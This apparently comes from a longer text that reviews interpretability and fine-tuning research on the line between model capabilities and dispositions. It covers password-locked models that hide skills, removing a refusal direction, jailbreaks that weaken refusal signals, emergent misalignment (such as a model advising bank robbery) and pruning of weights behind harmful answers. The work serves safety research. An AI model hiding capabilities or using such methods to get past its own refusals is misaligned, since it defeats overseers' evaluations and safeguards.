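Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did a similar study on a real language model, Llama-7B. The model reads a description of which object is in each of seven boxes, then has to name the contents of one box. Oddly, fine-tuning on arithmetic makes the model much better at this.

They looked for the parts responsible among the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions. They found 72 heads that could do the task as well as the whole model when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

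| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using an adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The circuit's heads also did the same job in every model, passing along the position of the box in question. Copying the circuit's activations from a fine-tuned model into the original made the original better at the task.

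The paper's title is a fair description, but enhancing an existing mechanism can still increase what a model is capable of. The task looks the same every time, so a disposition is unlikely to explain why Llama-7B failed a third of the time. Fine-tuning seems to have made a working mechanism more accurate, which is a gain in capability. It also added to the mechanism. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of about 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

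### Skills behind a password

In the work on stories and boxes, the researchers had to establish what the model could already do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) instead built models whose capabilities they knew in advance. By their definitions, a model *exhibits* a capability if it does well on typical inputs, and *possesses* it if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that contains a French dictionary wouldn't count as reasonable for showing that a model can translate French. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

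"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models" hid a capability by fine-tuning a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs as badly as one with 1 billion. The paper then tried to recover the strong answers by fine-tuning the model on prompts without the password.

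On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, recovery took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password.

This is less surprising given how little the model has to learn. It already contains a strong policy and a weak one, so an example only has to indicate which to use, and in principle that takes one bit of information. A page of good code clearly indicates the strong policy, but the answer to a multiple-choice question is poor evidence because the weak policy often picks the same letter.

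Reinforcement learning without demonstrations was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance on coding, where the weak answers were sometimes right, but did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was so poor that there was rarely a correct answer to reward.

Every locked model in these experiments already had the capability, so the results show when fine-tuning fails to find an existing skill, but not how often it creates a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a much simpler switch than whatever hides capabilities in ordinary models. When they trained very small models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data as when the lock was added later. That is still not much data, but it suggests that a lock added by fine-tuning is unusually easy to undo.

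### A hundred attempts

Developers now train most leading models to reason at length before they answer, partly by reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This training greatly raises scores on mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

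The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success on a problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 samples. The same model can therefore seem almost unable to solve the problem when given one sample (k = 1) but fairly capable when given 100 (k = 100).

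Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it solves 60% of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, while pass@100 falls from 87% to 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with few samples, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 samples per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with a single sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved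 at least once in 256 samples steadily fell.

With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on a set of school maths problems. Of the 25 problems that the base model solved in under 5% of its samples, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is even less likely to work because a program has to pass all its tests.

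They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the base model's own more typical solutions. They did this for only two competition problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating text from a stronger teacher model, had a different effect. A distilled model beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning selects among those the base model already has.

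### Gains beyond the base model

The claim about reinforcement learning depends on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the data its models were trained on at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when pretraining had barely covered the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. It produced no gain on tasks the base model already handled. The paper argues that the two sides of the debate had tested different kinds of tasks. Mathematics and programming are well covered in pretraining, and the studies that reported gains had often used invented tasks.

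There is a simple reason why the edge matters. In its basic form, reinforcement learning estimates the gradient on a problem x from sampled answers y as

average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where R(y) is the reward. If every sample is wrong, R is always 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 8 samples per problem, as in some of Yue and colleagues' runs, a problem with a 2% success rate yields at least one success about 15% of the time. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, it does so less than once in a thousand tries. The harder problem becomes learnable only if practice on easier ones first raises its success rate.

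*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this. The method uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that limit, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from three families, which is decent evidence that the whole procedure adds skill. But the new patterns come from the teacher, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.

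Agents that use tools pose a more direct challenge. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both k, the number of samples, and T, the number of rounds of tool interaction an agent is allowed. After reinforcement learning, the agent's lead over its base model grew as k increased, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. The study's explanation still involves selection, since training made the agent favour those of its existing strategies that more often led to a right answer. The agent improved mainly in how it used the information it found, rather than in what it searched for.

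The original finding has held up in the setting where it first appeared. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* reported that reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concluded that such training lets the model solve essentially no problems it couldn't already solve. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one base model, given the results with tools and unfamiliar tasks. As of late 2026, the sensible question is which tasks and training methods add new skill, since some clearly do.

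### Learning when to reason

Pass@k doesn't measure what changed inside a model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that change from parts, using nine pairs of a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length.

First they sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as setting a subgoal or checking a result. For each kind they found a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, pushes it towards that behaviour. Then they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's activations determine which vector to add, and the base model carries on from there. The score is

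gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

with each term standing for a model's accuracy. For example, one base model with 7 billion parameters got 71.5% on school maths problems, its thinking version got 93.4% and the hybrid got 90.7%, so the hybrid recovered about 88% of the gap.

The hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four thinking models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with vectors added at only about 5 to 12% of tokens. The average was about 11% for the other five models, which had learned at least partly by imitating written reasoning, even though steering affected more of their tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, and that imitation adds or changes the skills themselves. This fits Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

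The controls support this reading. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut this to 20–28%, and random vectors made the base model worse than it was unaided. A dozen or so vectors are also too few to contain the answers to a thousand maths problems.

Two things weaken the conclusion. First, the average hides a difference between models. For the two larger ones, the hybrid recovered only about 50 to 60% of the gap on the two harder sets of problems. The rest could be new skill or something that a few vectors can't express. Second, the thinking model has to run alongside the base model throughout to determine when and how to intervene. If knowing when to check a result takes some understanding of the problem, then the timing is partly a skill, and in this experiment it comes from the thinking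 model.

### Counting bits

If fine-tuning only selects among existing skills, it shouldn't need to add much information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed this to an extreme. Their adapter changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from W itself and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v, which many layers can share. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on school maths problems.

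Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes. That is too little to encode a course in arithmetic, so nearly everything the improved model uses must have been in the original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Whether the trained model is "near" the original depends on the measure, because the update is tiny in bytes but can alter weights throughout the network.

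The 15-point gain may be partly an artefact of testing. In another comparison, Morris and colleagues use a different team's score for the model before fine-tuning, which was 88% on the same kind of problem, 12 points higher than their own. If differences in prompting or grading can produce that gap, training the 13 parameters probably improved the score partly by changing the form of the answers. Still, on a broader set of six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics.

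With 13 parameters, fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution contains many irrelevant details that the training doesn't separate from the relevant ones, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a general way to count the information that fine-tuning puts into a model. Before the model trains on each new example, one records its loss in bits, which measures how much the correct answer surprises it. Adding these up gives the cost of learning from n examples. One then subtracts what n new examples would cost the finished model:

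EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples, and θ* is again the trained parameters. EDL, the excess description length, is the part of the total description length that corresponds to lasting improvement.

Two hypothetical models take the same test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.2 bits. One improves after 5 examples and the other after 60.

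| | Cost of learning | Cost for the finished model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after 5 examples | 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 bits | 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits | 9 bits |
| Improves after 60 examples | 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.2 = 128 bits | 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits | 108 bits |

The scores before and after training would not by themselves distinguish the two models. The EDL suggests that the first model needed to learn which of its skills to use, while the second had to learn the skill itself.

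In experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several families of models, Donoway and colleagues found that when fine-tuning brought out an existing skill, each further example added less information than the one before. When it taught a new skill, the information per example rose at first, as if several pieces had to be in place before any of them was useful. An adapter could hold about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter before it fell behind full fine-tuning when bringing out a skill, and more than 1 bit per parameter when teaching one. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

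Their best evidence is an intervention. They first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation, and then measured the target task. The pattern changed from teaching a new skill to bringing out an existing one, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The researchers knew the related skill had been missing because they had taught it themselves, so this experiment provides a comparison that the password experiments lacked.

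The measure depends on the training method, so a poor choice of step size can make a latent skill look absent. Learning the answer format also produces a quick early improvement unrelated to the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure so far covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it can't yet settle the dispute about reasoning.

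Facts behave similarly to skills. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models to match medical terms to their codes in a standard catalogue. The best predictor of how quickly a model learned a pair was whether it already had latent knowledge of it, meaning that the information was there but the model couldn't reliably give the code when it always chose the most likely token. The same term could be latent in one model and unknown to another. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore know nothing about the fact or almost know it.

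### Rare or weak?

The 2% model in the pass@k example could be either of two very different models. Harding and Sharadin's split of success into trying and succeeding shows why:

| | Tries the right method | Succeeds when it tries | Success per sample | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used skill | 2% | 100% | 2% | 87% |
| Weak skill | 100% | 2% | 2% | 87% |

Pass@k depends only on the product of the two rates, so the models score the same at every k. If training raises both models to a 50% success rate, their scores will still be identical, even though training changed a disposition in one and a capability in the other.

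Weak skills of this kind are probably common, because small errors compound over long solutions. A model that gets each of ten steps right 68% of the time completes the whole solution about 2% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so about 60% of the time. Training that produced this change would have made the model much better at every step, but a researcher who found complete, valid solutions among the weaker model's samples might conclude that training had taught it nothing new.

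Pass@k results can therefore overstate or understate how much skill fine-tuning adds, so evidence of changes other than in success rates deserves more weight. Password-locked models, the neurons that Jain and colleagues deleted, and the steering of models trained by reinforcement learning all suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model uses skills it already has. Distillation, teacher guidance, and reinforcement learning on tasks that pretraining hardly covered suggest that it can add new skills. The box-tracking circuit is best described as an existing skill that improved. As a rough rule, fine-tuning adds skill when it brings in information the model lacked, either from a teacher or from long practice at the edge of its ability, and otherwise mostly changes how the model uses its existing skills.

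Even steering doesn't cleanly separate capabilities from dispositions. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors can induce a model to check intermediate results, among other behaviours. A model that checks more often catches more of its mistakes, so strengthening this tendency makes it more capable of solving the whole problem. As with the grid agent that compares two paths, the tendency is a disposition relative to "checks its work" but may well be a capability relative to "solves competition problems". A developer who removed it would greatly lower the model's competition scores without impairing its arithmetic.

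## How is each represented inside a language model?

Someone could tell the grid agent's search program from its table by reading the code. A language model has no readable code of that kind, so researchers look for directions in its activations, which may show what information is present at some layer. They also look for sets of weights or for circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together.

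At each layer, a language model has a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, for every token it is processing. One can treat the list as a point h in a space with one dimension per number. To find a direction for some property, researchers do much what Mini and colleagues did to get their cheese vector, but average over many examples:

v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

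The product h · v then measures how far a new example lies in that direction. Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running, to

h′ = h + αv

They call this steering. A positive α moves the activations towards the property, and a negative one moves them away.

Measuring h · v without changing anything yields only a correlation, which can mislead. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports that some probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, perfectly separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. But so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate a small set of points under almost any labeling. Only the probes trained on the correct labels still worked on a political topic they hadn't trained on.

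Even an accurate probe doesn't show what the model does with the information. In four models, probes detected political sensitivity on unfamiliar topics with 94–99% accuracy. Of these models, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its sampled answers, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%. The models had much the same information but very different dispositions. Interventions such as steering add evidence about how a model uses information, because if changing h along v changes the answer, later layers depend on something in that direction.

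### Recognising harm and refusing

The best-known result of this kind is about refusal. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction was both necessary and sufficient for a chat model to refuse. Removing it largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction looked like a real counterpart of g, the number that determines which tile the grid agent heads for.

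But a model that refuses harmful requests also has to recognise them, so the refusal direction might have represented harm instead. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a second direction for harmfulness. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that chat software adds. Activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the earlier position, and by whether the model will refuse at the later one, where harmful requests that the model will accept are grouped with harmless ones.

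Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from the normal "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, steering along it should have changed the answer too.

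The second half of this test is weaker than the first because refusals often begin with "No", so the steering might have favoured that word regardless of the model's judgement. A reader discussing the work pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model more likely to output refusal words.

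Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal representation of those requests as harmful. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also weakened the refusal signal without making the model represent the requests as harmless. A filter built from the harmfulness representation in one model, Qwen2, was 75% accurate on harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for filtering.

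This is the closest known match to the split that Cloud and colleagues had in mind. Recognising a harmful request is a capability, like finding the red tile, and refusing it once recognised is a disposition. Fine-tuning can change refusal and leave recognition almost intact. But making a harmless request look harmful makes the model refuse it, as one would expect if refusal uses the result of recognition.

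The match is limited, because the capability here is recognising harm, whereas developers mostly want to delete the capability to *cause* it. A model that can't recognise a request for malware might write the malware more readily. *HARC* (2026) therefore fine-tunes a model to couple the two directions rather than remove anything, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

### From detection to refusal

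Frank looked in three models for the components that connect recognition to refusal, which two directions don't show, using prompts about Chinese politics and harmful requests. The most detailed results are for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Its signal for sensitive content forms around layers 15 and 16, and one head in layer 17 seems to start turning this signal into a refusal. This head attends to the relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on ordinary prompts with the same grammar.

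Frank tested ten candidate heads by swapping their activations between matched prompts. If a head matters, giving it the activation from an ordinary prompt should make the model's response to a sensitive prompt more ordinary, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. The head in layer 17 had the highest combined score for the two effects. Both effects were small, at 1.1% and 0.3% of the difference between the prompts, but the combined score was about 70 times the average expected by chance.

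Switching this head off weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Frank calls the early head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. The gate directly contributes less than 1% of the final push towards refusal and ranks 292nd among heads on this measure, so researchers who looked only for the heads with the largest direct effects on the output would have missed it.

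Frank used another of the models, Phi-4-mini, to test whether deleting the gate removes the disposition to refuse. People judged whether each response was a refusal.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 responses |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate only | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |

The gate had a measurable effect on later components but no clear effect on behaviour, while the ten heads had a large effect. In the third model, Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. So refusal has a localised trigger in these models, but the rest of the processing is spread across layers, in different places in each model. This is an example of Lewis's point that things with the same disposition can have different causal bases. Frank cautions that other dispositions, such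 as flattery, may be organised differently.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues extended the same approach to character traits in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or hallucination (stating invented facts). *VSPO* (2026) explains that these vectors are made by contrasting prompts or examples. Researchers might prompt a model to be sycophantic, prompt it not to be, and subtract the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. They can monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector from the activations while the model writes.

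Developers can also *add* the vector, but only during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. Suppose the training data are full of flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to make the model more sycophantic, because that lowers the loss. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, the loss starts lower, and the gradient pushes the weights less toward sycophancy. The developer removes the vector after training, which ideally removes the sycophancy too.

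In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi used this method to separate knowledge from a tendency. They taught a model 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training data ended. Training on such facts can also teach a model a broader tendency to state things it has no good grounds for. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly, up from about 6%, but it also hallucinated more. Preventative steering and subtracting the vector while the model answered could each bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 79% with preventative steering and to 37% with subtraction.

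That is a fairly good example of a model gaining a capability without most of the disposition that normally comes with it. The 37% is harder to interpret, because recalling a newly learned fact and inventing one may share some processing, so suppressing one suppresses the other. But the subtraction also lowered scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so it may simply have damaged the model.

A persona vector can also affect dispositions other than the one it is named for. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination, with and without preventative steering. They measured how often the models hallucinated and how often harmful requests succeeded on the HarmBench test.

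| Model | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Same, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

The vector for hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination, though in this case the side effect was welcome. The sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, and their direction varied across the three safety tests. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues note that the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals, so the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Even so, a developer who checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed the largest effect.

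Some of the trait may also remain under particular conditions. An alternative method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes the instruction after training. According to *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, restoring the instruction brings out less sycophancy in models trained with preventative steering than in those trained with inoculation prompting. This comparison is a useful check for a masked disposition.

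### A little bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a case of a disposition spreading. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice about health, law, money and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

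To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and steered the model with each. A "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

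The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its pretraining data, and that training on a narrow set of bad answers makes one of them more active because that character would give such answers. If so, the fine-tuning mostly changes a disposition, since the model could already imitate a villain. However, the toxic persona isn't the whole explanation. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce them. Models trained on different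 bad data also had different mixtures of active features.

Different fine-tuned models may use some of the same components. Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models, and Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) looked for the attention heads behind them. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

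They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial advice | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Extreme sports | 42% | 11% | 43% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the disposition, but it comes from only nine prompts. Some misalignment also remained in every copy. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may partly reflect the content or style of misaligned answers. Any direction computed by subtracting averages carries this risk, because the two sets of examples may differ in more than the intended property.

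### Where the skills are

Researchers studying capabilities look for components more often than directions. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that switching off as few as five attention heads could reduce a model's performance on mathematics or programming tests by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. They tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

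Testing every head separately would take thousands of evaluations, so they switched off random groups of heads and recorded the score each time. They then fitted

score = β₀ + (sum of xⱼ over the heads j that are off) + error

where β₀ is the score with every head on and xⱼ is the effect of switching off head j. The fitting method assumes that most of the xⱼ are zero, which lets it find the important heads with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. It also assumes that the effects roughly add up, which could hide a skill that the model has in two copies.

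A task's heads are necessary but not sufficient for it. When Bair and colleagues kept those heads and switched off most of the others, the model did badly. Some heads were important for many tasks, so deleting one of them would damage much more than the target task.

The study treated rhyming and swearing as capabilities. If a model swears less after losing a few attention heads, it may have lost the ability to swear, or it may only have a weaker tendency to do so. The method can't distinguish these, because it measures only how often the model succeeds. The same is true in principle of mathematics, where a head might help the model either attempt the right problem or solve it.

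How specific a target is may also affect whether it can be localised. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, report that they could not localise individual facts but could localise what many examples of a task have in common. This suggests that a developer would be more likely to find the part of a model that handles arithmetic than the part that stores one product from the multiplication table.

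Even when localisation seems to succeed, it calls for caution because it may not show where a fact is easiest to edit. Causal tracing corrupts a model's input, then restores its internal states one at a time to see which of them bring back a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relationship between the tracing results and how well edits worked at each location. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

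*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives a likely reason why localisation is only a starting point. Large models often represent the same information in several places and may use different ones for different inputs. Deleting a fact from a place that is important for recalling it may therefore leave a usable copy elsewhere.

### Taking the weights apart

Attention heads and neurons may also be the wrong units of analysis. They are convenient because the architecture defines them, but a single computation can be spread across several heads, each of which may also take part in other computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, divides up the model's weights instead.

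They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, each the product of a column of numbers u and a row of numbers vᵀ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that they try to keep small. They choose the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input. For each input, a second network estimates how important each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Each piece then gets a multiplier m, which can be anywhere between g and 1. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the piece partly or completely without affecting the output. If g is 1, the piece must stay.

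The output should stay nearly the same for *every* permitted combination of multipliers, which is difficult to achieve. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an activation and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, so under a weaker test the model might seem to need neither. Removing just one changes the activation, so both count as important under the stricter test. Braun and colleagues can't try every combination, so they use gradients to search for the ones that change the output most, and train the pieces to keep the output nearly the same under those combinations.

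They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and found many pieces with an interpretable role. Some computations in the attention layers spanned several heads. As a demonstration, they rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the edit had the expected effect.

This is probably the most careful attempt so far to find the parts a language model actually uses, but the model is tiny by current standards. The method also doesn't classify the pieces it finds as capabilities or dispositions. A piece that makes an emoticon more likely might help the model recognise where one belongs, or it might just make the model more inclined to produce them. To tell which, one would have to trace the piece's effects through the network.

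### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched the weights of much larger models for a specific target. They wanted to know what lets a model produce a harmful answer once something has got it past its refusals. For each weight w they computed

I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on a set of harmful answers. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(w), so a weight with a strongly negative score helps the model produce those answers. They computed similar scores on harmless tasks, and deleted the weights that mattered for the harmful answers but weren't among the most important for the harmless ones.

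Deleting about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, made the models give far fewer harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The models mostly kept their scores on general tests. Deleting weights found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous.

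Orgad and colleagues call what their pruning impaired a capability. Their evidence partly supports this, since preventing the model from refusing didn't restore the harmful answers and often produced incoherent text instead. But the model still had most of the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely brought the answers back. Cloud and colleagues expected a deleted disposition to return this easily, but not a deleted capability. The pruning may be best described as removing the link between a harmful request and the knowledge needed to answer it. That link is a capability if the behavior in question is answering harmful requests, but it looks more like a disposition if the behavior is using the chemistry the model already knows.

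As a control, Orgad and colleagues tried to separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way and could not, so the method does not produce a separation for every target. The separation they did find seems to depend partly on training. It was clearer in models with alignment training than in their base models, and in one family it grew gradually over successive stages, especially when training used preferences between answers. An instruction-following model without explicit alignment training had no such separation once the researchers disabled its refusals. Ordinary training can therefore make a behaviour easier to remove, apparently without anyone intending it.

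The same approach at least partly worked on emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues deleted selected weights before fine-tuning on bad data. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment elsewhere, which is some evidence that the broad tendency has a separate basis in the weights.

### Evidence against a clean split

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful and useful fine-tuning should interact with them differently.

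Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change to the weights that lay along the main safety directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones. Next they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the change along the safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. They conclude that changing the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour in general, not just on safety.

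This result is about broad sets of directions in weight space, so it doesn't rule out the small set of weights that Orgad and colleagues found by excluding the weights most important for harmless tasks. But it counts against the simpler plan of treating whatever safety training changed as the safety part of the network.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations, and found that harmful prompts and mathematics prompts occupied broadly overlapping regions. Two different sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics. That may seem to contradict the finding that models encode harmfulness along a direction, but the two can both be true. Imagine activations with just two numbers:

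| Prompt | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful, short | −10 | 1 |
| Harmless, long | 10 | −1 |
| Harmless, short | −10 | −1 |

Nearly all the variation in both groups is in the first number, so comparing their main directions would show complete overlap, even though the second number separates harmful from harmless perfectly. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues measured therefore shows that harmfulness is not among the largest differences between activations, but models may still represent it.

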